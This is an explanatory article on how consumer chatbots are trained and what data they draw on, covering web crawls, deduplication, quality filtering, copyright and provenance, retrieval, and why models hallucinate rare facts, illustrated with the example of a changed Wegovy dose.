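# The Data Behind Consumer Chatbots: Sources, Reliability and Copyright

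## What goes into a chatbot's answer

A consumer chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Developers build that function from an enormous amount of writing, including web pages, reference works, news stories and software code, most of which other people produced for other purposes. This writing has led to both complaints about wrong answers and lawsuits, because its errors can turn up in the answers and much of it is under copyright.

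In December 2026, someone in the United States might ask an assistant for the highest weekly dose of Wegovy, a semaglutide injection that doctors prescribe for weight loss. The maximum was 2.4 milligrams until March 19 of that year, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's medicines regulator, approved a stronger version and the maximum rose to 7.2 milligrams, as the Washington Examiner reported in *FDA greenlights higher-dose GLP-1 obesity shots* (2026). Whether the assistant gives the new number or the old one depends on which texts reached it, and how.

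### Tokens, weights and training

The assistant first splits the question into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each token has a fixed number, because the model can only process numbers. From these numbers, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the randomness with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could end in "right", "around" or "back". The same question can therefore get different answers.

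The model calculates the probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report on AI training, compares weights to the 2 and the 5 in the formula 2x + 5, where changing either number gives a different result for the same x. A language model has billions of weights. Before training they are random, and so is the output.

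Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives them useful values. The Office takes as its example a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The model receives "There are few" and computes its probabilities for the next token. The training program compares them with the word that Jane Austen actually wrote, "people", and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that makes "people" likelier in that place. It does this for every token in the passage, and then for the next batch of passages. In symbols, for a passage with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the program computes a loss

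$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The loss is small when the model gave high probabilities to the words that really came next. In the simplest version the program then replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, and $\eta$ is a small step size.

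OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same range, the highest on the form. That text includes leaflets, news stories and forum posts about Wegovy. The model learns the drug's maximum dose of 2.4 mg from such texts, not from a table that someone filled in. Each text that has the figure near the drug's name adjusts the model's weights slightly, making the model more likely to produce it.

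A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on a page of exam problems, instead of answering it. Post-training, the later training on selected examples and ratings, turns it into an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the data used for this as instruction tuning data (sample requests with good responses), reinforcement learning data (tasks on which the model earns a score) and human preference data (people's choices between competing answers). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Post-training adjusts the same weights that pretraining set. In the Wegovy case, it mostly affects whether the assistant gives a bare number, adds advice to see a doctor, or runs a web search before answering. But the examples also contain facts, some of which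 end up in the weights.

Users reach a chatbot's model only through a larger system that the company puts around it. The U.S. Copyright Office describes this system as controlling what flows in and out. Filters can block a question or an answer, hidden instructions steer the response, and many models now write out their reasoning before they reply. The hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the user's question all go into the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. The window held 512 tokens in OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, gives that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, which leaves room for many web pages.

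### Two routes from a source to an answer

A source can influence the Wegovy answer through the model's weights if the developer used it in training. The knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, limits this route. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation page lists a cutoff of January 2026 for the model, which the company released in June. From its weights alone, Fable 5 has no basis for reporting an American decision of March 19, and its most likely answer is 2.4 milligrams. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is April 30, six weeks after the decision. Its training data could include pages with the new figure, but it would also include several years of pages with the old one, which could still influence the answer.

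The other route is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents while answering a question and gives them to the model to read. The U.S. Copyright Office describes how this works in Claude, using the example of a question about which show won the top drama prize at the 2024 Emmy awards. The model writes a few search queries. The system sends them to a search engine and adds the full text of the top results to the prompt, and the model continues from this longer text. For Wegovy, one of the results might be the FDA press release announcing the 7.2 milligram dose. With that figure in the context window, "7.2" becomes a very probable next token. The model's weights have not changed, so it would give the old answer again in a new conversation without a search.

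When a chatbot searches the web, its answer still depends on its training. The model's weights produce the search query, determine how much each fetched page counts, and fill in what the pages leave out. For example, *Medicines regulator approves up to 7.2mg dose of semaglutide (Wegovy)* (2026), a notice from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, limits the 7.2-milligram dose to adults with a body mass index of 30 or more. The FDA also allows it for overweight adults who have a weight-related condition. A chatbot could take the dose from the American page and the eligibility rule from British text in its training data. It would then wrongly tell an American with a body mass index of 28 and a weight-related condition that they don't qualify, while linking to a correct source.

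When a chatbot fetches a page, the system can log and display its address, although the answer may not follow the linked page. The model's weights contain no record of their sources. Every passage in pretraining adjusts the same set of numbers, and the training program doesn't label the adjustments by source. The final weights combine small changes from trillions of tokens, and the individual changes can't be read from them, just as deposits can't be read from a bank balance.

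OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* calls the company's models "learning machines, not databases", and OpenAI also maintains that the models keep no copies of their training data. The first description is fair in that a model does not look up answers as a database does. The second claim is too strong, because OpenAI itself told the U.S. Copyright Office that a pretrained model can, on rare occasions, reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. Even then, the passage comes without the name of its source.

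Researchers can try to reconstruct the missing record afterwards. The obvious test is to train the model again without a given passage and see whether the answer changes, but pretraining is so expensive that nobody can repeat it for each passage. The usual substitute is an estimate. For a training passage $z_m$ and a question $z_q$ with its answer, one computes

$$-\nabla L(z_q)\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m),$$

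which approximates how much the loss on the answer would change if the passage were added to the training. The matrix $H$ corrects for the fact that the loss is more sensitive to some weights than to others. Roughly, a passage scores as influential if it pushed the weights in the direction that the answer needed.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a refined version of this to a model with 8 billion weights and a training set of 160 billion tokens. Their questions concerned simple facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. An earlier method did reasonably well when it ranked 300 candidate sentences for each fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 (a score of 1 means a right sentence always came first), but its score fell to 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. The new method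 did much better, though ordinary keyword search was still better at finding passages that state the fact. The new method was better at finding passages that raise the model's probability of giving the right answer, which the team checked by training the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. Many of these passages don't mention the fact but contain similar names or other facts of the same type.

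So there may be no single answer to where a chatbot got something, even for someone who holds all the training data. The two kinds of passage did overlap more as the models grew, which is somewhat encouraging. But GPT-6 Astra's training text is more than sixty times the size of the set in this experiment, and people outside OpenAI do not have it.

Later work has not closed the gap. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) gave nine downloadable models extra training on the FakeWiki corpus, so that the researchers knew which documents the models had seen, and then tried to identify the document behind each response. Their best method reached an average recall of 52.2 percent within its top ten candidates, compared with 37.3 percent for the strongest search method. That is a real improvement, but the conditions were far easier than those any outsider faces with ChatGPT.

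Tracing an answer to its training data is easier when that data can be searched. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages matching a model's output, though a match does not prove that the passage caused the output. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes a different kind of model, whose predictions pass through identifiable groups of training patterns and are therefore partly traceable by design. Connecting those groups to individual sources remains future work.

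### Provenance, and three questions about a source

A chatbot's weights don't record provenance, which is where a piece of data came from, who made it, when, and on what terms others may use it. Provenance matters because people often treat at least three questions about a chatbot's sources as one: whether a source is true, whether it is current, and whether the company used it lawfully.

Whether a source is accurate, whether it is current and whether a developer may lawfully copy it are separate questions. A 2025 news story that gives 2.4 milligrams as the American maximum was accurate when published but has been out of date since March 2026, and neither fact determines whether a developer was entitled to copy it. A pirated copy of the newest pharmacology textbook may be accurate on every page. A news archive that an AI company has paid to use is lawful training material, but it contains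 many facts that have since changed. When a company announces a licensing deal with a publisher, users learn that it has addressed the copyright question, but they learn little about whether the material is accurate or current.

The correct figure can depend on who is giving it. According to the FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, an adult should take no more than 4,000 milligrams of the painkiller a day, counting every medicine that contains it. The manufacturer of Tylenol, the best-known brand, decided to lower the limit on its Extra Strength label to 3,000, as The Week reported in *Time to cut back on Tylenol?*. Neither figure is a mistake, because the FDA's is a ceiling for all products together and the manufacturer's is a more cautious instruction for one product. If a chatbot blends the two from its weights and gives either number without its source, the user can't tell which limit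 it is. Knowing the source would not make it correct, but it would tell the user what the number means and where to check it.

### What copyright covers

The third question depends on copyright law. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds an author uses, but not facts. The American limit for Wegovy is a fact, so a chatbot that replies "7.2 milligrams a week" copies nothing that copyright protects, whichever article the number came from. The sentences in the Washington Examiner article about the decision are expression, so copying them could infringe copyright. Anyone in the United States may copy the FDA's own press release, because federal government works have no copyright there.

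Building the chatbot is different, because copyright also gives the owner control over copying, and a developer cannot extract a fact from an article without copying the article. A program downloads the page, other programs clean it and save it in a dataset, and the training software loads it again, perhaps more than once. Retrieval makes another copy when a user asks a question, and the answer may reproduce some of the wording. Each copy can raise a separate legal question. The law firm Cline Williams notes in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that, in the Office's view, discarding the data afterwards does not change the infringement analysis.

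AI companies rely heavily on the rule that copyright protects expression but not facts. In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, Google called models an encapsulation of "statistical facts", which would put the weights on the unprotected side. Universal Music Group replied with 500 instances in which, it said, a simple request to Claude for a song's lyrics had produced a nearly identical copy. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, trace the difficulty to the word "pattern", since a pattern may be as general as English word order or as specific as a whole verse. Training does not distinguish between the two. Correctly predicting a reporter's phrasing in a news story lowers the training loss in the same way as correctly predicting a dose the story mentions. How much protected wording a given model holds therefore has to be measured. Whether the copying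 was lawful is a separate question, which in the United States usually depends on fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors.

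## Where training text comes from and how it is chosen

Developers collect training text from web crawls, books, reference works, forums, code, licensed archives, their own users' conversations and the output of older models. They then discard much of it, so what a model can learn depends on the selection as well as the sources.

Commercial developers describe their sources only in outline. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and names 46 models for which the lab found none. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.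 In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complained that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls, although the form asks for them. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were just as general in their first filings under a California disclosure law.

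The selection process is easier to study because some groups publish whole corpora along with their methods. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account, describing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens built at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, documents the data for its Olmo models in a similar way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report removing duplicates and filtering their data, so their methods probably resemble the published ones, but their summaries give no token counts for these steps.

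### Web crawls

A crawler is a program that downloads a page, collects the links on it and follows them to other pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, runs one and gives the copies away. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest release holds 2.20 billion pages, which the crawler fetched between November 6 and 19 from 34.2 million registered domains. That is an average of about 64 pages per domain, far fewer than a large newspaper has published, so each release is a sample of the web.

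About 768 million of the addresses in the November release were new to the archive, so roughly two-thirds of the pages were return visits. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives similar figures for the month before. Return visits capture changes to a page, but they also mean a page that stays online for years can appear in dozens of releases.

OpenAI lists Common Crawl among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic lists it for Claude Opus 5. Most developers that use it don't say which release they used, as AIAL points out, so outsiders can't look up which pages could be in a model's training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, does not name Common Crawl. It describes the company's public datasets as covering sectors "such as educational, government, legal, and research".

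All three companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI says its crawled material dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned from pages that were thirteen years old. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. Google's crawlers also supply its search index.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch some or all of their pages. OpenAI and Anthropic report that their crawlers follow these instructions (Anthropic adds "where appropriate") and do not get around paywalls, passwords or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that screen out automated visitors. Publishers can use a separate control, Google-Extended, to stop Google from training Gemini on pages it crawls.

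A publisher that blocks only ClaudeBot may still find its pages in Anthropic's data, because Common Crawl could have copied them. OpenAI reports that it also applies the instructions publishers give its own crawler, GPTBot, to public web datasets when it has those instructions. The form also includes a question about how a developer respects opt-outs, including those that apply to third-party datasets, and Anthropic describes only ClaudeBot's behavior in its answer.

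### Books, reference works, forums and code

Books have long been common in training corpora. Anthropic reports that part of the Opus 5 corpus comes from "acquired physical texts". OpenAI and Google do not mention books in their summaries, but OpenAI lists document-hosting and sharing services among its most relevant crawled sources, and people upload books to such sites. Some developers have taken books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute them without the copyright owners' permission, and authors have sued over this. OpenAI used the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude for GPT-6 Astra.

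Wikipedia is much smaller than a web crawl, but developers use it both as training text and as a standard for judging other text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model was trained on a given text, Ai2 trained its OLMo 2 models on filtered web pages, academic papers, a second set of scientific papers, math web pages, mathematical proofs and code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and code from GitHub repositories with permissive licenses. For Claude, Anthropic also uses specialized datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, and its crawled material includes technical documentation and open-source software.

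Forum posts are used as training text, and forum users have also helped to choose other pages. According to Penedo and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, which served as the measure of quality. OpenAI now lists "community and general-interest sites" among its most relevant crawled sources but does not name any. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped Reddit users' comments to train Claude. AIAL found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's disclosure.

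### Licensed archives and machine-written text

OpenAI answered the form's question about commercial licenses with "Other" instead of yes or no. Its partnerships with publishers may include the right to display their content in its products, access to non-public archives and metadata, or both. It does not seek partnerships solely for publicly available data. So an announced deal between OpenAI and a newspaper may mainly cover what ChatGPT can show, and it doesn't establish that the paper's articles were used for training. Anthropic answered yes to the same question but named no partners, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro card lists licensed data without further detail. The later card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes the training dataset by referring to the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

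Models also write part of the training text. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialized internal and outside models to add examples in languages, subjects and formats where other text is scarce. Google used its Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic used some models it has not released. Model-written text has no author to credit or source page to check. If GPT-5.6 writes a practice question about Wegovy, the dose comes from the model's weights or its prompt.

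Speech is another source of text. GPT-6 Astra's corpus includes more than a million hours of audio, which OpenAI used partly as transcripts. A lecturer's slip of the tongue or a transcription error can reach the model this way.

### Users' conversations

All three companies train on some of their users' chats, but on different terms. OpenAI may use individuals' conversations in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, unless the user's settings or an opt-out prevent it. Anthropic's notice on model training lists three cases: the user has opted in, submitted the chat as feedback, or written something the company flagged as a violation of its usage policy. Google trains on chats with Gemini Apps under its terms of service, and asks for consent where the law requires it.

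A ChatGPT user who doesn't want their chats used for training therefore has to opt out. A Claude user can leave the training permission off and avoid the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which submit the chat as feedback, although Anthropic may still use a flagged chat. Menu names change, but in 2025 ChatGPT's setting was "Improve the model for everyone", under Data Controls; Claude's was in its privacy settings; and Gemini users had to turn off the saving of their activity. Opting out affects only later training, because nobody can remove one person's chats from a model already trained on them.

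Chats can also contain other people's writing. Someone who pastes a subscriber-only article into a chatbot and asks for a summary may put that article into a training set, even if the publisher has told crawlers not to collect it.

### Extracting the text

Common Crawl distributes each release both as raw pages, with their HTML code and a record of each request, and as text only. Penedo and colleagues found that the text version kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, so they extracted the text again from the raw pages with a program called trafilatura. They then trained small models of 1.71 billion weights that differed only in their data, and those trained on the new extraction scored higher.

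The team made its other choices in the same way. For each version of the data, it trained two models, usually on 28 billion tokens each, and averaged their scores on eight tests of common sense, science and school knowledge. In total it trained more than 70 models, which took about 80,000 hours on high-end graphics chips. So "better data" here means data that raises scores on these tests, and none of them includes questions about the current dose of a medicine.

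Next the team removed adult sites with a list of blocked addresses and kept the pages that a language classifier rated at least 0.65 likely to be English. About 40 percent of documents pass the language test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), a follow-up that turns the other 60 percent into a multilingual corpus. The team then used simple rules to remove pages with problems such as too few words or too much repetition. These steps left about 36 trillion tokens from the 96 Common Crawl releases that existed at the time.

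### Removing duplicates

The web contains a lot of repeated text, because sites copy each other's articles, mirror whole collections and fill thousands of pages from one template. Training on repeated text can lower a model's performance and makes the model more likely to memorize passages word for word. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so Penedo and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. It lists every run of five consecutive words in each document. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the program records the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity $s$, the share of all their distinct runs that appear in both.

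The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of 8. It treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

Two documents that share half their runs have about a 5 percent chance of counting as duplicates. The chance is about 77 percent if they share three quarters of their runs, and a match is almost certain if they share 90 percent. The program groups matching documents and keeps one from each group, chosen at random.

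The random choice can keep an outdated page instead of a current one. Suppose two websites carry the same 500-word page about Wegovy, but one has changed "2.4" to "7.2" in three places. Each change affects at most five runs, so the pages still have a similarity of about 0.94, and the program will almost certainly treat them as duplicates. The page with the old dose has the same chance of being kept as the corrected one.

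Removing duplicates across the entire archive worked less well than the team expected. The team worked backward from the newest release, deleting from each older one any text that also appeared in a newer one. Only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than models trained on data with all the duplicates left in. To find out why, the team looked at a release from 2013, where this procedure had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. It removed duplicates within the deleted text, then trained one model on that and another on the kept text, and the model trained on the deleted text did better. The kept text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, apparently because good pages tend to stay online, so they had reappeared in later releases and been deleted from this one.

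The team therefore removed duplicates only within each release, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that stayed online can still appear once per release, up to 96 times, which in effect gives it more weight. This may improve average quality, since better pages seem to last longer, but it also favors old statements over new ones. For example, by the time a regulator changes a drug's dose, a 2022 page listing the old dose may have been archived many times.

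Not all later projects have followed this choice. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) removes duplicates across most of its data despite the FineWeb result. Its main reason is that losing good pages does less harm when the supply of text is much larger. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its newer models, presents tools for removing duplicates across trillions of tokens.

Overlap between corpora is another reason to remove duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which covers small models that run on a phone or laptop, combined Ai2's web data, a web corpus called DCLM and an educational selection from FineWeb. All three come from Common Crawl, and Wikipedia appeared in two of the project's sources. Removing duplicates within and across sources cut 11.6 percent of the tokens. The last step compared numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words, so two notices that differ only in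 a dose could count as duplicates.

### What a quality filter scores

A quality filter is a rule or small model that selects which of the remaining pages to keep. The simplest rules are based on the text's form. Those used to build C4, an early web corpus, removed lines without a final punctuation mark and pages that were too short or contained a curly bracket, a common sign of computer code. Penedo and colleagues tested these rules individually and in combination. The punctuation rule was the single rule that most improved scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, but it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. The other rules combined improved scores more and removed about 7 percent. The researchers kept these other rules and added new filters, leaving a final corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

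Other filters measure how closely a page resembles text that the developers consider good. The CC-100 corpus used a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and kept text with low perplexity, meaning text that the model predicted well. Perplexity is $e^{L/n}$, where $L$ is the training loss for a passage of $n$ tokens. RedPajama used a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia from random web pages, and GPT-3's developers trained theirs on WebText, Wikipedia and books.

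A perplexity score barely depends on whether a statement is true. Suppose that in a 500-token page about Wegovy, the Wikipedia model gives "2.4" ten times the probability of "7.2" in the sentence about the maximum dose. Replacing the old figure, 2.4, with the new one, 7.2, adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the page's total loss, which raises its perplexity by less than half a percent. This small increase counts against the correct page, because the scoring model learned from older text. Careless writing has a much larger effect because it raises the loss at many tokens.

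FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, chosen using a language model's ratings instead of a reference text. Meta's Llama 3 rated sample pages for educational value on a scale of 0 to 5, and the FineWeb team trained a classifier on those ratings to score the rest. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a minimum score of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, while a minimum of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion, about 9 percent of FineWeb.

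| Stage of FineWeb | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, blocked sites, English only, basic rules | about 36 trillion |
| Duplicates removed within each release | 20 trillion |
| C4 rules (except final punctuation) and the team's own filters | 15 trillion |
| Educational score of at least 2 | 5.4 trillion |
| Educational score of at least 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did far better on multiple-choice exams covering academic subjects and school science. A page that explains things clearly is probably also more accurate than an average web page, if only because it isn't spam or gibberish. But the rating model judged how well a page would teach, so a clear lesson with an outdated figure could score as highly as one with a current figure.

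High test scores can also overstate how well the filter works. In a paper that Common Crawl features on its home page, Nathan Godey and colleagues found that filters of this type amplify benchmark contamination, meaning they tend to favor pages containing questions that researchers later use as tests. Part of the improvement from a quality filter may therefore come from models having seen the test questions during training.

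Developers choose how strictly to filter web text. *OLMo-Detect* explains that Ai2 used DCLM's selection for the web portion of OLMo 2's training data, which keeps the 10 percent of pages that a classifier ranks highest. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* removes only about 3 percent of the English text. Both projects describe the text they keep as high quality.

*MobileLLM-R2* keeps the filters already applied to its source corpora, then scores each text by its estimated effect on the abilities the developers want, rather than by general quality. This resembles the influence estimates that researchers use to trace an answer to its training data. Of these methods, only this one is directly linked to correct answers, because a page with a wrong dose would score badly if the target questions asked about that dose. But target questions can cover only a small fraction of the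 facts on the web, and pages about other facts get their scores for reasons other than accuracy.

The large companies may still have better checks internally. Google says it filters for quality partly to "improve training data reliability". That might include judging how trustworthy a source is, but Google does not explain how the filter works.

### How much each source counts

After filtering, developers decide how much of each source to use. If a share $w_i$ of the training tokens comes from source $i$, and $L_i$ is the average loss per token on that source, training lowers

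$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta).$$

Doubling a source's share of the training text doubles its influence on the model's weights. Developers can raise that share by including more of the source or by repeating it.

For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 published how it assembled a training mix of 6 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion. Common Crawl supplied 8.14 trillion tokens of the pool and 4.51 trillion (76.1 percent) of the mix. Web documents averaged about 840 tokens in the pool and about 1,430 in the mix, so the selection favored longer pages. Ai2 used two new methods to build the mix. One sets each source's share within the limits of how much text it can supply, and the other, quality-aware upsampling, draws more heavily on pages that score well for quality.

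Ai2 also considered only pretraining sources with enough tokens to matter at that scale. It kept valuable but small sources for midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training. This is sensible, since a few million tokens would have little effect among 6 trillion. But it also means that a medicines regulator's press releases, which are authoritative but few, have little influence in pretraining compared with the many web pages that repeat or garble them.

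Repetition can also come from a shortage of text. *OLMo-Detect* reports that Ai2 trained the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 4 trillion tokens, using each token once. Ai2 needed 6 trillion tokens for the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, so it went through the same mix one and a half times.

In these summaries, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say what share of the training text came from each source. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned from Common Crawl, partners' archives and synthetic text, but readers cannot tell from the summary whether the archives made up a tenth of the mix or a thousandth.

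### One page from the crawl to the model

If Common Crawl copied the Washington Examiner's article on the stronger Wegovy dose in the spring of 2026, the raw record would contain the whole page, including the reporter's name, the publication date and any copyright notice, along with the web address and the time of the copy. At this point, someone could still work out who wrote the text and when. Any terms of use would probably be on a separate page, which the crawler might not have copied.

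Text extraction would remove the menus and the footer, probably along with the copyright notice. The reporter's name and the date might survive extraction if they were close to the article. C4's original punctuation rule would probably then remove them, since lines like "By Jane Smith" and "March 19, 2026" don't end in a period. FineWeb left that rule out but adopted another C4 rule that drops lines about terms of use and cookie policies. If a sentence setting conditions on reuse survived extraction, this rule could delete it.

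If other sites had copied the article, the program that removes duplicates would keep one version at random, possibly a repost with a different name or no name. A short news item might then miss the cutoff for an educational corpus, while a thorough 2024 guide that gives 2.4 milligrams as the maximum would pass easily.

A dataset can store each page's web address and the time it was copied in fields beside the text, but the page's license is harder to recover. Hugging Face releases FineWeb under ODC-By, a permissive license that covers rights in the database as a collection but not the copyright in each article. A developer who downloads the corpus sees one permissive label on trillions of tokens of text that belong to many owners.

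The training program usually reads only the text field, leaving the address and the time of copying in the dataset. It feeds the text to the model in fixed-length stretches, which were 2,048 tokens long in the FineWeb experiments. If the reporter wrote that the FDA had approved the dose "on Thursday", meaning March 19, 2026, the model would receive the word with nothing to identify which Thursday it was.

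## How errors in the sources reach the answers

A chatbot can repeat a falsehood from its training text, or produce a new one even if that text was entirely true. How often either happens depends largely on how many times the relevant facts and errors appear in the text.

### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025, researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama also each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. Yet large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how often a fact appears in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a less famous person's may appear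 only in an obituary.

Their analysis concerns what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but nothing else about a person reveals a birthday, so the model needs a text that states it. The analysis assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer, equally likely to be any of the possible ones, and that users' questions cover the same people in the same proportions as the training text. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99 percent, the model's error rate satisfies

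$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training statements, and $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the share of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance. For a language model, $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model produces answers to which it assigns more than a certain probability and how often those answers occur in the training text. If there is a gap, scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down would lower the training loss, so pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

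Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only that once. The singleton rate is then 20 percent, and a calibrated pretrained model should get about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. About a fifth of new questions will therefore concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The model will still usually give a date, because that is how the training text answers such questions, and the date will be right about once in 365 tries. The 2,000 people who appear once only indicate how many others are missing, so the errors need not fall on them.

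The 20 percent is an expected rate, not a guarantee. With $N$ at 10,000, the third term of the formula is about 0.90, which pushes the guaranteed minimum below zero. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the corrections shrink to about 0.02 and the guaranteed minimum is about 18 percent. $N$ counts statements, not people. If the data covered 10,000 people, 2,000 of them mentioned once and the others ten times each, $N$ would be 82,000 and the singleton rate only 2.4 percent. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about how the probabilities behave, an earlier version of the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it.

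Even so, a finished assistant doesn't have to invent facts. A program that looked up answers in a fixed table and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it wouldn't be calibrated in the sense above. Post-training can move a model in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues (three of the four authors work at OpenAI) argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. With a penalty of 9 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent.

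The 20 percent figure does not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, which have been through post-training and can search the web. Their errors probably still cluster on arbitrary details that few pages mention, such as a minor official's date of birth. Searching helps when a page with the detail exists, but the model again has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Training text contains errors, and models reproduce some of them. Models tend to repeat what appears often, and a popular myth or an outdated drug dose may appear on far more pages than its correction. Post-training reduces some of these errors, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, perhaps because they are familiar enough for developers to target.

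### Rare facts among poor text

A fact can also get lost in a large amount of useless text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this using biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Because they had made up every fact, they could calculate how much information a model had stored. Small models trained from scratch stored about 2 bits per weight (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer) when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times.

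The researchers then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, using biographies of 100 million other invented people. Each of these people appeared less than once on average, so the model had almost no chance of learning about any of them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, yet the models stored up to 20 times less useful information than without the junk. More training made up for most of the loss. With 300 appearances of each useful fact, the models stored about 3 times less than the original models trained without junk, and with 1,000 appearances, 1.3 times less.

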